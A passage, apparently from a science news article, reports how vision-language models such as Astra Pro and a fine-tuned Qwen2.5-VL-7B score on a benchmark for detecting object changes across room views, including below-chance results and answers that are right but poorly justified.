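| An object was rotated | 76.0% | 7.2% |

Astra Pro's scores in the table range from nearly human to far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model can score below chance because many questions include an unchanged view that looks suspicious, for example because something hides an object. When Cao and colleagues replaced these views with clear ones in an earlier trial, Astra Pro found every swap and every missing object, and its score on moved objects rose from below 30% to above 60%. Its main difficulty was telling a change in the room from a change in the camera's position.

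Across the six models, 29.5% of correct choices came with an explanation that was false or insufficient. Astra Pro scored 34.9% when only well-supported answers were counted.

Even this gap may close quickly. Cao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on 700 of the questions and tested it on 201 others. When the training material included explanations, the model's score rose from 21.9% to 41.8%, slightly above Astra Pro's score on the full set, and its score on rotated objects rose from 24% to 58%. But its learning was fragile. When the researchers showed it the four views in four different orders, it answered only 11.9% of the questions correctly in every order.
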